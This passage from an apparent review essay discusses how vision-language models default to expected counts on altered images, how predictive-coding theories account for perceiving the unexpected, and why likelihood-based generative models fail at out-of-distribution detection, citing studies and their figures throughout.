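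All five models scored 100 per cent on 66 unaltered images when asked to identify the subject and give the usual count or, for illusions, the textbook answer. When Vo and colleagues showed them a normal animal next to its altered version and asked whether the two had the same number of legs, the models correctly said no only 11.76 per cent of the time.

Vo and colleagues showed the animal pictures to 78 volunteers, who chose from several possible answers. With two seconds to look, the volunteers answered correctly about the altered animals 93.75 per cent of the time. With a fifth of a second, they were right half of the time and gave the usual number in 34.44 per cent of their answers. As with Bruner and Postman's playing cards, people give the usual answer more often when they have little evidence. The models had the full image, yet they gave the usual number far more often than the volunteers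 with the least time did.

### Removing the surroundings and reasoning for longer

Vo and colleagues suspected that familiar surroundings prompt the usual answer, so they masked the background. Accuracy rose from 17.05 to 38.14 per cent, and the share of biased answers fell from 75.70 to 35.12 per cent. Other wrong answers replaced many of the biased ones, rising from about 7 to about 27 per cent of the total.

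Vo and colleagues also found that, among models that write out their reasoning before answering, accuracy rose with the length of the reasoning to a peak of about 40 per cent on a subset of the questions, then declined. The bias rate kept falling, so after the longest reasoning the models often gave neither the usual answer nor the right one. Vo and colleagues call this overthinking, but the finding is a correlation, and models may reason longest about the pictures that are hardest for them.

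Telling the models to ignore prior knowledge and use only what is visible raised accuracy by only 1.87 points. Zooming and cropping software helped o4-mini little overall, partly because the model used it on only 29.66 per cent of questions. When it used the software, its accuracy averaged 51.59 per cent, but was only 8.33 per cent on animals.

### When the picture itself creates the expectation

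The patterned grids involve no common knowledge, because Vo and colleagues invented them. Each cell contains circles or tally marks, and their number rises from one at the edge of the grid to a maximum in the middle. One cell breaks the pattern, for example by having one mark too few, and the model has to say how many marks that cell contains. The expected number comes from the surrounding cells.

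The models gave the number expected from the pattern in 43.45 per cent of cases. Vo and colleagues conclude that the models favour the dominant pattern in an image as well as common knowledge. If so, a few dozen regular cells are enough to produce the effect, which does not require extensive training text about a subject such as dogs.

The results do not rule out a simpler explanation, which is that the models may have read the wrong cell. The number of marks depends on a cell's distance from the edge, so the odd cell usually has neighbours that contain the predicted number. A model that read one of those neighbours by mistake would give the "biased" answer without having predicted it. About a third of the answers matched neither the true number nor the predicted one, which suggests that the models often misread the grids. The check on unaltered images did not include the grids, so we don't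 know how well these models read a grid with no odd cell.

### CounterCount

In *CounterCount*, Alzahrani, Bin Hemid and colleagues (2026) built a larger and more varied test. For each pair of images, they generated a realistic picture of a familiar subject, then had the same generator change only the number of one part. People checked every pair. The 554 pairs cover 379 subjects, including a giraffe with five heads, a gecko with one leg and a Japanese flag with two red circles. Most of the counts are small, because models count less reliably as numbers rise. In the main test, a model chooses among the true number, the usual number and two others.

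Sixteen models averaged 91.6 per cent accuracy on the normal pictures and 49.5 per cent on the altered ones. They chose the usual number for 39.1 per cent of the altered pictures and one of the other two wrong numbers for 11.4 per cent.

People scored 98.9 and 97.5 per cent. These figures are somewhat higher than an individual viewer would score, because each is based on a majority vote among 25 people per picture. The participants had also passed a qualifying trial in which six of the ten pictures were altered, so they knew that unusual counts were possible, while the models had no such practice. Still, the 48-point gap is too large for these differences to explain much of it.

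The models gave the usual number for 73 per cent of altered bugs but only 9 per cent of altered buildings. This makes sense if a stronger prior leads to more errors, because every normal insect has six legs, while the number of chimneys on a cottage varies.

### Do the models simply count badly?

Vision-language models also miscount things that have no usual number, so these results might reflect poor counting rather than stored knowledge. The perfect scores on unaltered pictures are weaker evidence against this than they seem, because a model that cannot count at all can still say that a normal dog has four legs. In CounterCount, accuracy on altered pictures fell from 69 per cent with two parts to count to 20 per cent with seven or more, while accuracy on normal pictures showed no such decline. Stored knowledge apparently made up for the models' poor counting on normal pictures.

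The bias rate is better evidence, but it is weaker for the animal pictures. Every altered animal has exactly one extra leg, so a model that misses one leg gives the usual number by accident. This is less of a problem in CounterCount because many of its changes are larger. There, 77 per cent of the wrong answers were the usual number, compared with the third expected if they were spread evenly over the three wrong options.

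Poor counting is an even weaker explanation for the errors on pictures with parts removed, because a model that overlooks legs should report too few. When Alzahrani and colleagues removed parts, the models gave the usual number, which was too high, in 64 to 67 per cent of cases, compared with 22 to 36 per cent giving the usual number when parts were added.

Poor counting is also part of the problem, because models often give a wrong number even when they stop giving the usual one. Vo and colleagues showed o4-mini one labelled picture of a four-legged animal and one of a five-legged animal, and warned it that the next animal had an unusual number of legs. Its bias rate on animals fell from 97.25 to 13.04 per cent, but its accuracy reached only 8.30 per cent. With the same examples and warning, GPT-4.1's accuracy rose from 9.52 to 60.81 per cent. It may have counted better, or it may have copied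 the answer "five" from the example, since five was correct for about three quarters of the test animals.

Some much smaller models did well on the same pictures. Moondream-2B, which has been trained to mark the position of each object it counts, got 74.36 per cent of the altered animals right. Vo and colleagues used the number of marked positions as its answer, so the model did not have to state a number. Moondream-2B did worse than the large models on some other tasks, and scored zero on the grids.

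Stored knowledge and poor counting probably make each other worse. The precision formula in the previous section gives the prior more weight when the count is less reliable. A model that counts badly should therefore rely more on the usual number, which usually works unless someone has altered the picture.

### The information is partly there

Vo and colleagues also tested where in the model information about the extra leg is lost. They trained *linear probes*, simple classifiers that read a model's internal activations, on a small open model called LLaVA-OneVision. A probe on the vision encoder's output distinguished four-legged from five-legged animals with 95.26 per cent accuracy. The complete model's accuracy was 49.71 per cent, no better than chance, and it answered "four" for 99.43 per cent of the five-legged animals. A probe on the last layer of the language model was still 89.08 per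 cent accurate, so most of the information reached the end of the model without affecting the answer.

Vo and colleagues conclude that the language model overrides what the encoder has detected. When they repeated the test with four or five plain rectangles, for which there is no usual number, the complete model scored 65.52 per cent. This is higher than its score for animals, which fits their explanation, but well below the probe accuracy of 99.42 per cent. So the model fails to use some of its visual information even when no stored fact competes with it.

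Overriding the encoder is also not obviously a mistake. If the probe is equally reliable for both kinds of animal, a result of "five legs" favours five over four by about 20 to 1. That is enough to justify answering "five" in the experiment, where half of the animals had five legs. But if one dog in a thousand had five legs, which is surely far too many, the probability of a fifth leg after such a result would still be only about 2 per cent, as it was for the misprinted card after one glimpse. A system tuned to ordinary dogs should therefore answer "four" unless it has better evidence, for example from examining each leg separately, or some indication that the picture may be unusual.

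Alzahrani and colleagues tried several ways of getting models to use more of the visual evidence:

- They blurred everything except the parts to be counted, which raised accuracy on altered pictures by 4.3 points.
- They warned the models that some images had been altered and that they should count only what they saw, which also added 4.3 points.
- They measured *attention* inside two models, meaning the numerical weights that set how much each part of the input contributes to the next token. The parts to be counted received 35.2 per cent more attention before correct answers than before wrong ones in one model, and 19.6 per cent more in the other.
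- They artificially increased the attention to these parts in 14 models, which added 3.3 points on average. They had chosen the best of 12 settings for each model, so this is close to the most the method could achieve.

These gains are all small compared with the 42-point gap between normal and altered pictures. They support the claim that models neglect some usable evidence, but not that this neglect explains most of the failure.

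In another test, Alzahrani and colleagues replaced the subject's name with a generic word, such as "this animal" instead of "this parrot". Accuracy and bias hardly changed. The model evidently recognises the parrot from the picture and can answer "two legs" without the word. Alzahrani and colleagues infer that the knowledge must originate on the visual side, but the test does not establish this, because recognising the parrot visually could trigger a fact that the language model learned from text.

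In Vo and colleagues' test, adding names to the questions did lower the average accuracy of two models, by 4.75 points, and o4-mini's accuracy on chess pieces fell from 44.10 to 15.62 per cent. Accuracy on animals did not change, but it was already near zero and could hardly have fallen. A name may make little difference when the picture already clearly identifies the subject, and more when the model would otherwise have examined the picture piece by piece.

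### Models of 2026

The low scores in the table come from models released in the first half of 2025. Vo and colleagues later added GPT-5, which reached 30.72 per cent, and xAI's Grok 4, which reached 17.71. GPT-5's improvement was uneven, as it answered 84.72 per cent of the chess-piece questions correctly but only 4.76 per cent of the questions about altered animals.

CounterCount tests sixteen models, including several from 2026. Anthropic's Claude Sonnet 5 had the highest score on normal pictures, 96.9 per cent, but scored 47.5 per cent on altered ones. Google's open model Gemma 4 31B had the highest score on altered pictures, 64.6 per cent. These scores are much higher than those of the 2025 models on Vo and colleagues' test, but this doesn't show progress because the two tests are too different. CounterCount is multiple-choice, with four options, and most of its changes are something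 other than adding a single leg.

Alzahrani and colleagues ran the main test with extended reasoning switched off, which may understate what some models can do. Switching it on in four open models raised their scores by only 3.8 points on average. The researchers did not test the largest 2026 models from the leading companies.

Larger models are not reliably better. Vo and colleagues found higher bias rates in the larger of two Pixtral models and the larger of two Qwen2.5-VL models, and suggested that more knowledge brings more bias. But in CounterCount, larger models usually did better on altered pictures than smaller ones in the same family, except in the Gemma 3 family. CounterCount's later comparison covers more models, so size probably helps somewhat in recent families.

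A closer view helps only some models. In *Seeing What Is Actually There*, Sun, Tu and colleagues (2026) tested models on pairs of normal and altered images in five areas, including missing object parts, fashion logos and brain scans. GPT-5 fell from 78.3 per cent on the originals to 46.7 on the altered images, and Claude Sonnet 4 from 70.7 to 46.6. The questions began with a reminder of the usual fact, which makes this test harsher than the other two. Adding crops and enlarged views of the altered region improved these two models' results, but made little difference to those of several open models or worsened them.

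One report of a much better score comes from AnotherWrapper (2026), a website that compiles model scores. In October 2026, it listed ByteDance's Seed 2.1 Pro at 83.6 per cent on a test it calls "Vlmsarebiased", presumably the one by Vo and colleagues. The listing omits which questions the score covers and whether the model used tools, so it is weak evidence. If the score is right, at least one model now overcomes most of the bias on these pictures. But the pictures are public, and a developer could have trained a model on them or on similar ones. Such a model might still miscount when a picture contains a different kind of change, such as a giraffe with two heads.

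## Whether the brain flags what it failed to predict

When a student mistakes a red six of spades for the six of hearts, the image reaching the student's eyes still matches no ordinary card. If some part of the brain registers the mismatch, the student may look again and correct the mistake. Predictive coding implies that brains constantly produce such error signals, but these have been hard to measure. Researchers also disagree about whether unexpected things are easier or harder to perceive.

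### Two theories with opposite predictions

Press, Kok and Yon (2019), in *The Perceptual Prediction Paradox*, describe a conflict that they think most researchers had ignored. In Bayesian theories, perception is biased towards what is likely. The brain could do this by turning up the *gain*, or amplification, on neurons that represent what it expects. People should then perceive expected things more readily and more clearly, as participants did when Pinto and colleagues cued them to expect a face.

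Cancellation theories hold that the brain suppresses what it predicted and saves its limited capacity for the rest. When someone reaches for a cup, the predicted touch of the cup feels faint, which makes it easier to notice if the cup slips. These theories could explain why people cannot tickle themselves. Experiments also support them, since people often perceive predictable touches, sounds and images as less intense than unpredictable ones.

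Each theory describes something useful that perception could do, but neither is enough alone. A brain that always favoured the expected would be slow to learn that something had changed, but if it always favoured the unexpected, it would often mistake random noise for important information.

Press and colleagues reject the idea that cancellation applies only to the results of a person's own movements. Someone drinking coffee in a dark kitchen gets noisy input about their own hand and would benefit from relying on expectation, while someone who comes home to a tiger on the sofa needs to notice it even though they did nothing to cause it. Press and colleagues also suspect that some of the evidence for cancellation reflects a more general effect. When people move a limb, the nervous system dampens all touch on that limb, expected or not. Researchers who compare touch during movement with touch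 at rest can mistake this dampening for cancellation of a prediction.

Their *opposing process theory* puts the two mechanisms in sequence. Perception is first biased towards what is expected, possibly even before the input arrives. If the input turns out to be very surprising, the brain releases catecholamines, chemical messengers that include noradrenaline and dopamine. These amplify the brain's response to sensory input, and the eyes tend to move towards the surprising event. If the input is only slightly different from what was expected, the second stage never starts, and the person continues to perceive roughly what they expected.

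### Surprise as a change of belief

The second stage needs a measure of surprise that ignores noise. Press and colleagues use the *Kullback–Leibler divergence*, which compares the observer's beliefs before and after the input. For a list of hypotheses, it is

D = Σ q · log₂(q / p)

where p is the probability of a hypothesis before the input, q is its probability afterwards, and the sum runs over all the hypotheses. The result is in bits. The misprinted card, to which the observer gave a prior probability of one in a thousand, shows how the measure behaves:

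| What the observer gets | Strength of the evidence for a misprint | Probability of a misprint afterwards | Surprise |
|---|---|---|---|
| One hazy glimpse | 20 to 1 | 2% | 0.06 bits |
| One clear look | 8,000 to 1 | 89% | 8.4 bits |

The card and the prior are the same in both rows, but the clear look produces about 145 times as much surprise. The hazy glimpse hardly changes the observer's belief that the card is ordinary. A faint unexpected event therefore does not trigger the second stage, however improbable it was. Surprise also requires a definite expectation. If the observer had thought misprints were as common as ordinary cards, the same clear look would produce only about 1 bit of surprise.

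This measure works fairly well for flickering leaves, which are a problem for raw prediction error. Their movements do not change what the observer believes is there, so the surprise stays close to zero.

It works less well for truly novel things, because the sum covers only hypotheses the observer already has. If an observer takes an animal unknown to science for "some kind of deer", the animal produces about as much surprise as a deer would. The second stage can help an observer who has begun to suspect that something unlikely is there, but it cannot supply a missing hypothesis.

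The theory may also explain why earlier experiments disagreed. Those that found people perceive expected things better often used faint signals, which would not trigger the second stage. Those that found people perceive expected things more weakly typically used clear signals and asked how intense they were.

### Early and late advantages

*Predicted Action Consequences Are Perceptually Facilitated Before Cancellation* (Yon and Press, 2017) provides the most direct behavioural evidence for a switch. In cancellation models, the brain subtracts its prediction from the outset, so the expected results of a movement should immediately seem weaker. Instead, people perceived expected results as more intense than unexpected ones 50 milliseconds after the results appeared, and as less intense by 200 milliseconds. The study is not an independent test of the opposing process theory, because two of the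 three people who proposed the theory ran the study, and the theory was built partly to explain its findings.

If the timing is correct, the second stage would have come too late in Zivony and Eimer's experiments. The mask had already replaced the unexpected digit, so raising the gain would mostly have amplified the mask.

McDermott and colleagues, in *Dissociable dynamic effects of expectation during statistical learning*, tested the theory with electroencephalography (EEG), which records voltages from the scalp and can follow brain activity millisecond by millisecond. Thirty-one people watched pairs of pictures. A beach or a barn, for example, came before a church 75 per cent of the time. Nobody told the participants about the pairings, and their only task was to press a button when a picture was upside down. Brains respond less to repeated pictures, expected or not, so the experimenters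 generated about 3,500 pictures with AI to avoid showing the same one twice.

They then trained a classifier to identify the category of the second picture from the EEG. If the classifier does better on expected pictures, the EEG presumably contains more information about them. It did better on expected pictures between 123 and 180 milliseconds after they appeared, and better on unexpected ones between 280 and 296 milliseconds. The theory predicts this order, although the second advantage lasted only 16 milliseconds.

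The results look less favourable when the session is divided into quarters. McDermott and colleagues focused on the first two quarters. Only the late advantage for unexpected pictures was reliable in the first, and only the early advantage for expected pictures was reliable in the second. The sequence within a single act of perception therefore appears only when the quarters are averaged together, and it may combine two effects from different stages of learning. McDermott and colleagues suggest that higher brain regions learn the pairings first and gradually pass the predictions down to lower ones, but they call this speculative.

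In the peer reviews of an earlier version, published by the journal eLife, one reviewer wrote that the EEG results "only partly support the hypothesis". Another doubted that they were reliable, partly because every participant saw the same pairings. If a barn happens to look more like a church than a library does, that difference could affect the classifier even if participants had learned nothing. The same reviewer objected that the earlier version didn't compare the quarters directly. The final version includes that comparison: the response to unexpected pictures changed between quarters, while the response to expected ones did not change reliably.

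The study also leaves open whether either effect influences what people perceive. In a later task, 21 of the participants took an average of 599 milliseconds to classify expected pictures as indoor or outdoor scenes, and 624 milliseconds to classify unexpected ones. This difference was not larger in people with larger neural effects, although the recordings and the task took place at separate times.

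Other recent results are mixed. *Faster But Less Precise* reports that people process expected events faster but encode them less precisely, which is compatible with two opposing processes. Most findings in *The effects of action-based predictions in early visual cortex*, a brain-imaging study, matched the theory, but stimuli that people produced themselves evoked stronger responses, which none of the competing theories predicted. *Violating statistical structure impairs detection of deviant and incidental events* found that people were worse at detecting events when a regularity broke down, which is hard to reconcile with any theory in which surprise sharpens perception.

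### Does the brain respond less to what it expects?

Many versions of predictive coding predict *expectation suppression*, a weaker neural response to a stimulus when the observer expected it. The response could weaken through *dampening*, in which the brain suppresses the neurons that represent the expected stimulus, or through *sharpening*, in which it suppresses the other neurons, so that total activity falls but the remaining activity represents the stimulus more clearly. Dampening should make it harder for a classifier to decode expected stimuli from neural activity, and sharpening should make it easier. In *Action sharpens sensory representations of expected outcomes*, Yon and colleagues (2018) asked 20 people to move a finger while a hand on a screen moved the same finger or a different one. Their classifier was more accurate when the fingers matched, which is evidence for sharpening.

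Critics question whether the suppression exists, because several other effects can produce similar results. Expected stimuli are often repeated, and neurons respond less to repetition. Participants may also have seen the unexpected stimuli less often during the experiment, so the brain may be responding to their novelty. Surprising stimuli also attract attention and widen the pupils, which can affect brain-imaging signals. The difference between responses to expected and surprising stimuli might even come entirely from a stronger response to the surprising ones. To rule that out, an experiment needs a neutral condition in which neither stimulus is more likely.

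den Ouden, Kashyap and colleagues (2025), in *Limited Evidence for Probabilistic Cueing Effects on Grating-Evoked Event-Related Potentials*, designed an experiment to avoid these problems. Forty-eight people learned that coloured rings predicted whether a disc of horizontal or vertical stripes would follow. Depending on the ring, a given orientation had a probability of 10, 25, 50, 75 or 90 per cent. The experimenters told participants these probabilities and trained them until they responded faster and more accurately to the likelier discs. In the main task, participants saw a ring and then two discs, and judged whether the discs had the same orientation. The ring predicted only the first disc.

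The *event-related potential*, the average voltage that follows a stimulus, did not differ reliably between any of the probabilities. The estimated differences were generally below half a microvolt. A classifier sensitive to subtler patterns also failed to distinguish expected discs from surprising ones. The same recordings did show a clear change in the response from 76 milliseconds onwards when the second disc repeated the first, so the equipment and sample were good enough to detect an effect of that size.

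The one exception was that, between 281 and 302 milliseconds, a classifier was better at identifying the orientation of discs with a 10 per cent probability than of discs with a 90 per cent probability. This is almost exactly when McDermott and colleagues found their late advantage for unexpected pictures. The difference also appeared only for the most extreme contrast in probability, as it should if surprise has to cross a threshold before the second stage starts. But EEG researchers measure voltages relative to a *baseline*, a short stretch of recording from before the stimulus. When den Ouden and colleagues took the baseline from before the ring instead of just before the disc, the difference vanished. The match in timing between the two studies is worth following up, but both effects are fragile.

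A null result like this is hard to interpret. The participants knew the odds, but their visual systems may not have used them, especially since the ring didn't help with comparing the two discs. *Multimodal evidence challenges the effectiveness of probabilistic cueing for establishing sensory expectations* also found no expectation suppression for visual stimuli, and raises the same doubt about probabilistic cueing in general. The surprise may also have been too mild. A clearly visible disc with a probability of 10 per cent produces 3.3 bits of surprise, compared with 8.4 bits for the misprinted card. And since participants had been told to expect such a disc one time in ten, seeing one gave them no reason to change what they believed about the ring.

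The brain seems to respond more clearly when a stronger expectation is violated. Den Ouden and colleagues note that recordings from macaques have shown effects after weeks of training on sequences, but not consistently after shorter training. People have a lifetime of practice in predicting how their own movements will change what they see, and *Visuomotor mismatch EEG responses over occipital cortex of freely moving human subjects* reports robust responses when what they saw did not match how they moved.

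The evidence is also better for an extra response to surprise than for a reduced response to the expected. *Evidence for early and late prediction error-associated ERP responses during probabilistic cueing* reports a stronger early response to surprising stimuli than to neutral ones, but evidence against a reduced response to expected ones (expectation suppression). This is a problem for versions of predictive coding that require both effects. It matters less for whether people notice the unexpected, which depends mainly on the response to surprise.

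### An error signal that may need attention

An error signal would be most useful for things the observer was not attending to, because it could direct attention to them. Researchers long thought they had found such a signal in the *mismatch negativity*, a slight dip in voltage at the scalp when a rare stimulus interrupts a regular series. Stefanics, Astikainen and Czigler (2015), in *Visual mismatch negativity (vMMN)*, described a growing number of studies in which the brain detected even small visual changes that violated unconscious expectations.

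Later results cast doubt on this for vision. Smout and colleagues (2019), in *Attention promotes the neural encoding of prediction errors*, found that attention greatly strengthened the brain's response to a surprising orientation. Without attention, the visual mismatch negativity was absent. Male and O'Shea (2023), in *Attention is required for canonical brain signature of prediction error*, investigated whether this absence had some other explanation, such as a failure to replicate, but they did not find the usual signal either. Male explained in *Attention is required for a popular brain signature of prediction error* (Medical Xpress, 2023) that the signal does not occur for subtle irregularities that people are not attending to, even though the brain has encoded the regularity they break. She and O'Shea did see a possible earlier signal, which seems to come from the first visual area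 of the cortex.

*Statistical learning attenuates visual activity only for attended stimuli* (Richter and de Lange, 2019) reports a similar result from brain imaging. Participants learned which object followed which, whether or not they were attending to the objects. Unattended objects still activated the visual cortex, but expected and unexpected ones did so equally strongly. The brain had apparently learned the pattern and received the input, but did not register that they disagreed.

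If prediction errors generally arise only for things a person is already attending to, they cannot be what draws attention to those things. That would seriously weaken the argument that prediction errors make new things stand out. The evidence does not yet show this. Male and O'Shea tested slight irregularities, whereas a tiger on the sofa differs from an empty sofa in size, colour and movement, any of which might attract attention without a prediction. The early response in the recent cueing study also did not depend on attention. Testing whether large unexpected objects capture attention requires experiments in which people are busy with something else.

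### A network whose errors signal novelty

Even if the recordings are unclear, a simulation can show whether prediction errors would work as a novelty signal. Li, Tang and Bogacz (2025), in *Predictive Coding Model Detects Novelty on Different Levels of Representation Hierarchy*, built networks with separate units for values and errors. After training, they measured the novelty of an image by its *energy*, half the sum of the squared errors.

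Their simplest network predicts each pixel from the others. Suppose there are only two pixels, with brightness measured from the average, and neighbouring pixels tend to match, so the best prediction for each is 0.7 times the other. If both pixels have brightness 1, each error is 0.3 and the energy is 0.09. If one is 1 and the other is −1, the errors are 1.7 and −1.7 and the energy is 2.89, about 32 times as high. Each pixel is as far from average as before, and only the combination is unusual. The network can therefore detect a new arrangement of ordinary parts.

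This helps with photographs, in which neighbouring pixels are usually similar. In a 1973 experiment, people who had viewed 10,000 pictures picked the familiar one out of a pair 83 per cent of the time. The network matched human performance on small photographs, while several other memory models did much worse. The comparison favours the network, because it trained until its errors stopped falling, whereas the people saw each picture once.

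Li and colleagues then trained a three-layer network on 100 handwritten 4s. They tested it on those same 4s, on new 4s, and on 5s and 9s. For each image, they let the network adjust its hypotheses to explain the image as well as it could, then measured the error that remained at each layer.

At the bottom layer, which handles pixels, the new 4s differed from the familiar ones with a *sensitivity* (d′) of about 2, meaning that the average energies of the two groups were about two standard deviations apart. At the top layer, the sensitivity was close to zero, so new 4s were barely distinguishable from familiar ones. The lower layers distinguished 9s poorly from new 4s because the two digits have similar pixels and edges, but the top layer distinguished them better.

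When only the meaning of a scene is new, as with a pram on a motorway, an observer who relied on the lower levels would miss what is new. An observer who added up the errors from all levels might also miss it, because ordinary variation in thousands of pixels could outweigh a single high-level error. Li and colleagues avoid this by reading each layer separately. A similar problem affects artificial models that give one error score for a whole input.

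The simulation is a limited guide to how the brain would respond to a pram on a motorway. Its top layer had learned what an average 4 looks like, which is much simpler than knowing what belongs on a motorway. It also tests novelty, whereas den Ouden and colleagues tested familiar discs that were merely unlikely. Li and colleagues point out that real neurons in several brain areas respond less and less as a picture is repeated, as the error units in their simulation do. Shrinking prediction errors could explain this, but simple fatigue in the neurons would produce much the same pattern. Den Ouden and colleagues argue that repetition and expectation have separate effects, because they easily found an effect of repetition but hardly any effect of expectation.

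### Why minimising error does not mean avoiding surprise

In *A Nice Surprise?* (2017), Andy Clark discusses why people travel, gossip and read detective novels if their brains work to reduce prediction error, when staying in a dark, silent room would seem to reduce it more. Part of his answer is that evolution has shaped people to expect food, warmth and company, so the room would increasingly violate their predictions. Exploring can also reduce error in the long run, because people predict better once they know more about their surroundings. Clark adds that cultural practices such as art and science teach people to expect and seek out new experiences.

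This explains why people investigate things they are uncertain about. A person who feels certain that a room is empty has no such reason to check it.

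## When a model's own probability score misses the unfamiliar

In the simulation by Li, Tang and Bogacz, the network's error was larger for pictures it had not learned than for familiar ones. Engineers who want to use such errors as an alarm have an easier start than neuroscientists, because they can read every error exactly from a computer.

*Out-of-distribution inputs* come from a different source than the training data. The obvious way to detect them is to train a generative model on normal inputs, then flag any new input that the model reconstructs badly or assigns a low probability. Christopher Bishop proposed a version of this for neural networks in 1994. The method requires no abnormal examples, so it is attractive for detecting dangers that nobody has listed.

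For pictures, the model's score is usually a probability *density*, the probability per unit of volume in the space of all possible pictures. A colour picture of 32 by 32 pixels has 3,072 brightness values, so it is a point in a space of 3,072 dimensions. Researchers often convert the density into *bits per dimension*, roughly the number of bits needed to store each brightness value with the model. Unfamiliar pictures should get a lower density and therefore need more bits.

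### House numbers that score higher than photographs

Nalisnick, Matsukawa and colleagues found the opposite in *Do Deep Generative Models Know What They Don't Know?* (2018). They trained a model called Glow on CIFAR-10, a collection of small photographs of animals and vehicles. Glow turns pictures into random noise through reversible steps, so it can compute the density of any picture exactly. The researchers then gave Glow pictures from SVHN, a collection of house numbers photographed from the street.

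Glow needed 3.464 bits per dimension for new photographs like those it was trained on, but only 2.389 for pictures of house numbers. Over 3,072 dimensions, that is a difference of about 3,300 bits per picture, so the model gave a typical house number a density about 2³³⁰⁰ times that of a typical photograph. A detector that flags low densities would therefore have flagged the familiar photographs of cats and lorries and missed the house numbers.

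The same thing happened when they trained Glow on pictures of clothing and tested it on handwritten digits. It also happened with two other types of model, including PixelCNN, which predicts each pixel from the ones before it, much as a language model predicts tokens. But a model trained on house numbers correctly gave photographs a lower density than house numbers. And although the photograph model gave house numbers a high density, it never produced anything like one when the researchers used it to generate pictures.

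### The densest point is not where the samples are

A simple example shows how something can have a very high density and still never occur. Suppose a model generates 1,000 independent numbers, each from a bell curve with a mean of 0 and a standard deviation of 1. If r is the distance of the resulting point from the centre, the logarithm of its density is

log p = constant − r²/2

At the centre, r² is 0. For a typical sample it is about 1,000, because each of the 1,000 squared numbers averages 1. The log density is therefore about 500 *nats* (natural-log units) higher at the centre, so the density there is about 10²¹⁷ times as high.

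Yet almost every sample lies between 29 and 34 units from the centre, and fewer than one in 10²⁰ lies within 25. The probability of landing in a region is its density multiplied by its volume, and in 1,000 dimensions the volume near the centre is tiny, because doubling the radius of a ball multiplies its volume by 2¹⁰⁰⁰.

Similarly, if a coin lands heads 60 per cent of the time, the single most probable sequence of 1,000 tosses is all heads. It is about 10⁷⁰ times as probable as any particular sequence with 600 heads, but there are so many sequences with about 600 heads that one of them practically always comes up.

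Mathematicians call the region where the samples fall the *typical set*. In a follow-up paper, *Detecting Out-of-Distribution Inputs to Deep Generative Models Using Typicality* (2019), Nalisnick, Matsukawa and colleagues suggested that images of house numbers have a high density but lie outside this region. Their test compares the average log density of a batch of inputs with the average for the training data, and flags the batch if its average is much higher or much lower. With a model trained on photographs, the test flagged 42 per cent of batches of two house-number images and every batch of ten. It wrongly flagged about 1 per cent of batches of ordinary photographs.

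The need for batches is a serious limitation, because a single strange input among nine normal ones would barely change the average. The test also fails if two kinds of picture have the same density. When Nalisnick and colleagues trained Glow on celebrity faces, its densities for faces and for photographs of animals and vehicles overlapped almost completely, so the test could not distinguish them.

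### Simple pictures need fewer bits

House numbers are also much simpler than photographs of animals, with large areas of nearly uniform colour. Serrà, Álvarez and colleagues (2019), in *Input complexity and out-of-distribution detection with likelihood-based generative models*, tested whether this simplicity explains the high scores of house numbers. Among a dozen collections of pictures, a model trained on photographs gave plain single-colour squares the highest densities and random noise the lowest. When they merged the noise's pixels into progressively larger blocks, its density rose at every step. They also measured complexity by compressing the pictures with ordinary software such as PNG. The correlation between compressed size and the model's log density was stronger than −0.9, so the compression software alone would have detected unfamiliar pictures about as well as the model did.

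Caterini and Loaiza-Ganem (2021), in *Entropic Issues in Likelihood-Based OOD Detection*, explain this with a standard equation. For pictures from any source Q, the average number of bits a model needs is

average bits = D(Q, model) + H(Q)

H(Q) is the *entropy* of the source, the number of bits that even a perfect model of Q would need. D is the Kullback–Leibler divergence, the extra bits needed because the model learned something other than Q. Unfamiliarity increases D, but an alarm based on the model's density responds to H(Q) + D.

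In experiments by Nalisnick and colleagues, a Glow model trained on house numbers needed 2.057 bits per dimension to encode new ones, so the entropy of house numbers cannot be much higher than that. A Glow model trained on photographs needed 2.389 bits per dimension for house numbers. At least 0.33 of those bits, or about 1,000 bits per picture, are therefore a penalty for unfamiliarity. The alarm does not detect this penalty because photographs have much higher entropy, so they still need more bits than house numbers do.

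To correct for this, Serrà and colleagues subtract the compressed size of each picture from the number of bits the model needs to encode it. If a general-purpose compressor needs fewer bits than a model trained on photographs, the picture is probably unlike the photographs the model learned from. As with the misprinted card, a low probability under one hypothesis is little reason to reject it unless another hypothesis explains the input better.

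The measure of success was the *AUROC*, the chance that a random unfamiliar picture gets a higher novelty score than a random familiar one. A perfect detector scores 1 and guessing scores 0.5. For house numbers, Glow's density alone scored 0.083, and subtracting the compressed size raised this to 0.950. For traffic signs, the AUROC rose from 0.609 to 0.931.

*Likelihood-based Out-of-Distribution Detection with Denoising Diffusion Probabilistic Models* (2023) reports that complexity also strongly affects diffusion models, a newer kind of model that generates pictures by gradually removing noise. It proposes a similar correction.

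### High density in a tiny volume

The entropy equation explains why house numbers can score highly, but not why the model fails to generate them. In *A Geometric Explanation of the Likelihood OOD Detection Paradox*, Kamkari, Ross and colleagues (2024) argue that this happens because the model gives house numbers a high density within a region of almost no volume.

Suppose a model spreads 99.9 per cent of its probability evenly over an interval of length 1, and the remaining 0.1 per cent evenly over a separate interval of length 0.0001. The density in the short interval is 10, about ten times as high as in the long one, yet only about one sample in a thousand comes from it. With thousands of dimensions, a region can have a far higher density than this and a far lower probability.

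Simple pictures fit into small volumes because they vary in fewer ways. Kamkari and colleagues estimate the *local intrinsic dimension* of a picture, roughly the number of independent directions in which it could change while its density stays high. They flag a picture if its density is low, or if its density is high but its local dimension is low.

They compared this method with several others on the same models. One of these, the likelihood ratio, subtracts the score of a second model trained on deliberately corrupted pictures. The table gives the AUROC for three combinations of training and test pictures. The top four rows use a *flow*, a model from the same family as Glow.

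| Novelty score | Photographs, then house numbers | Photographs, then faces | House numbers, then photographs |
|---|---|---|---|
| Flow: density alone | 0.063 | 0.391 | 0.987 |
| Flow: corrected for compressed size | 0.835 | 0.479 | 0.771 |
| Flow: likelihood ratio | 0.299 | 0.396 | 0.302 |
| Flow: density and local dimension | 0.936 | 0.655 | 0.987 |
| Diffusion: density alone | 0.064 | 0.360 | 0.996 |
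| Diffusion: reconstruction error | 0.876 | 0.630 | 0.984 |
| Diffusion: density and local dimension | 0.944 | 0.648 | 0.996 |
| Normalized autoencoder | 0.919 | 0.887 | 0.948 |

In the last column, density alone is almost perfect, and two of the repairs do much worse. Researchers who test a repair only on the famous failures can easily miss this. Li, Wang and colleagues (2024), in *Resultant*, found the same pattern for other repairs, and they consider the ultimate cause of the high densities unresolved.

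The scores for density combined with local dimension are somewhat inflated. This method has two thresholds, and the calculation uses the best pair for each false-alarm rate. Someone without examples of unfamiliar pictures can't know which pair is best.

### Would a better model help?

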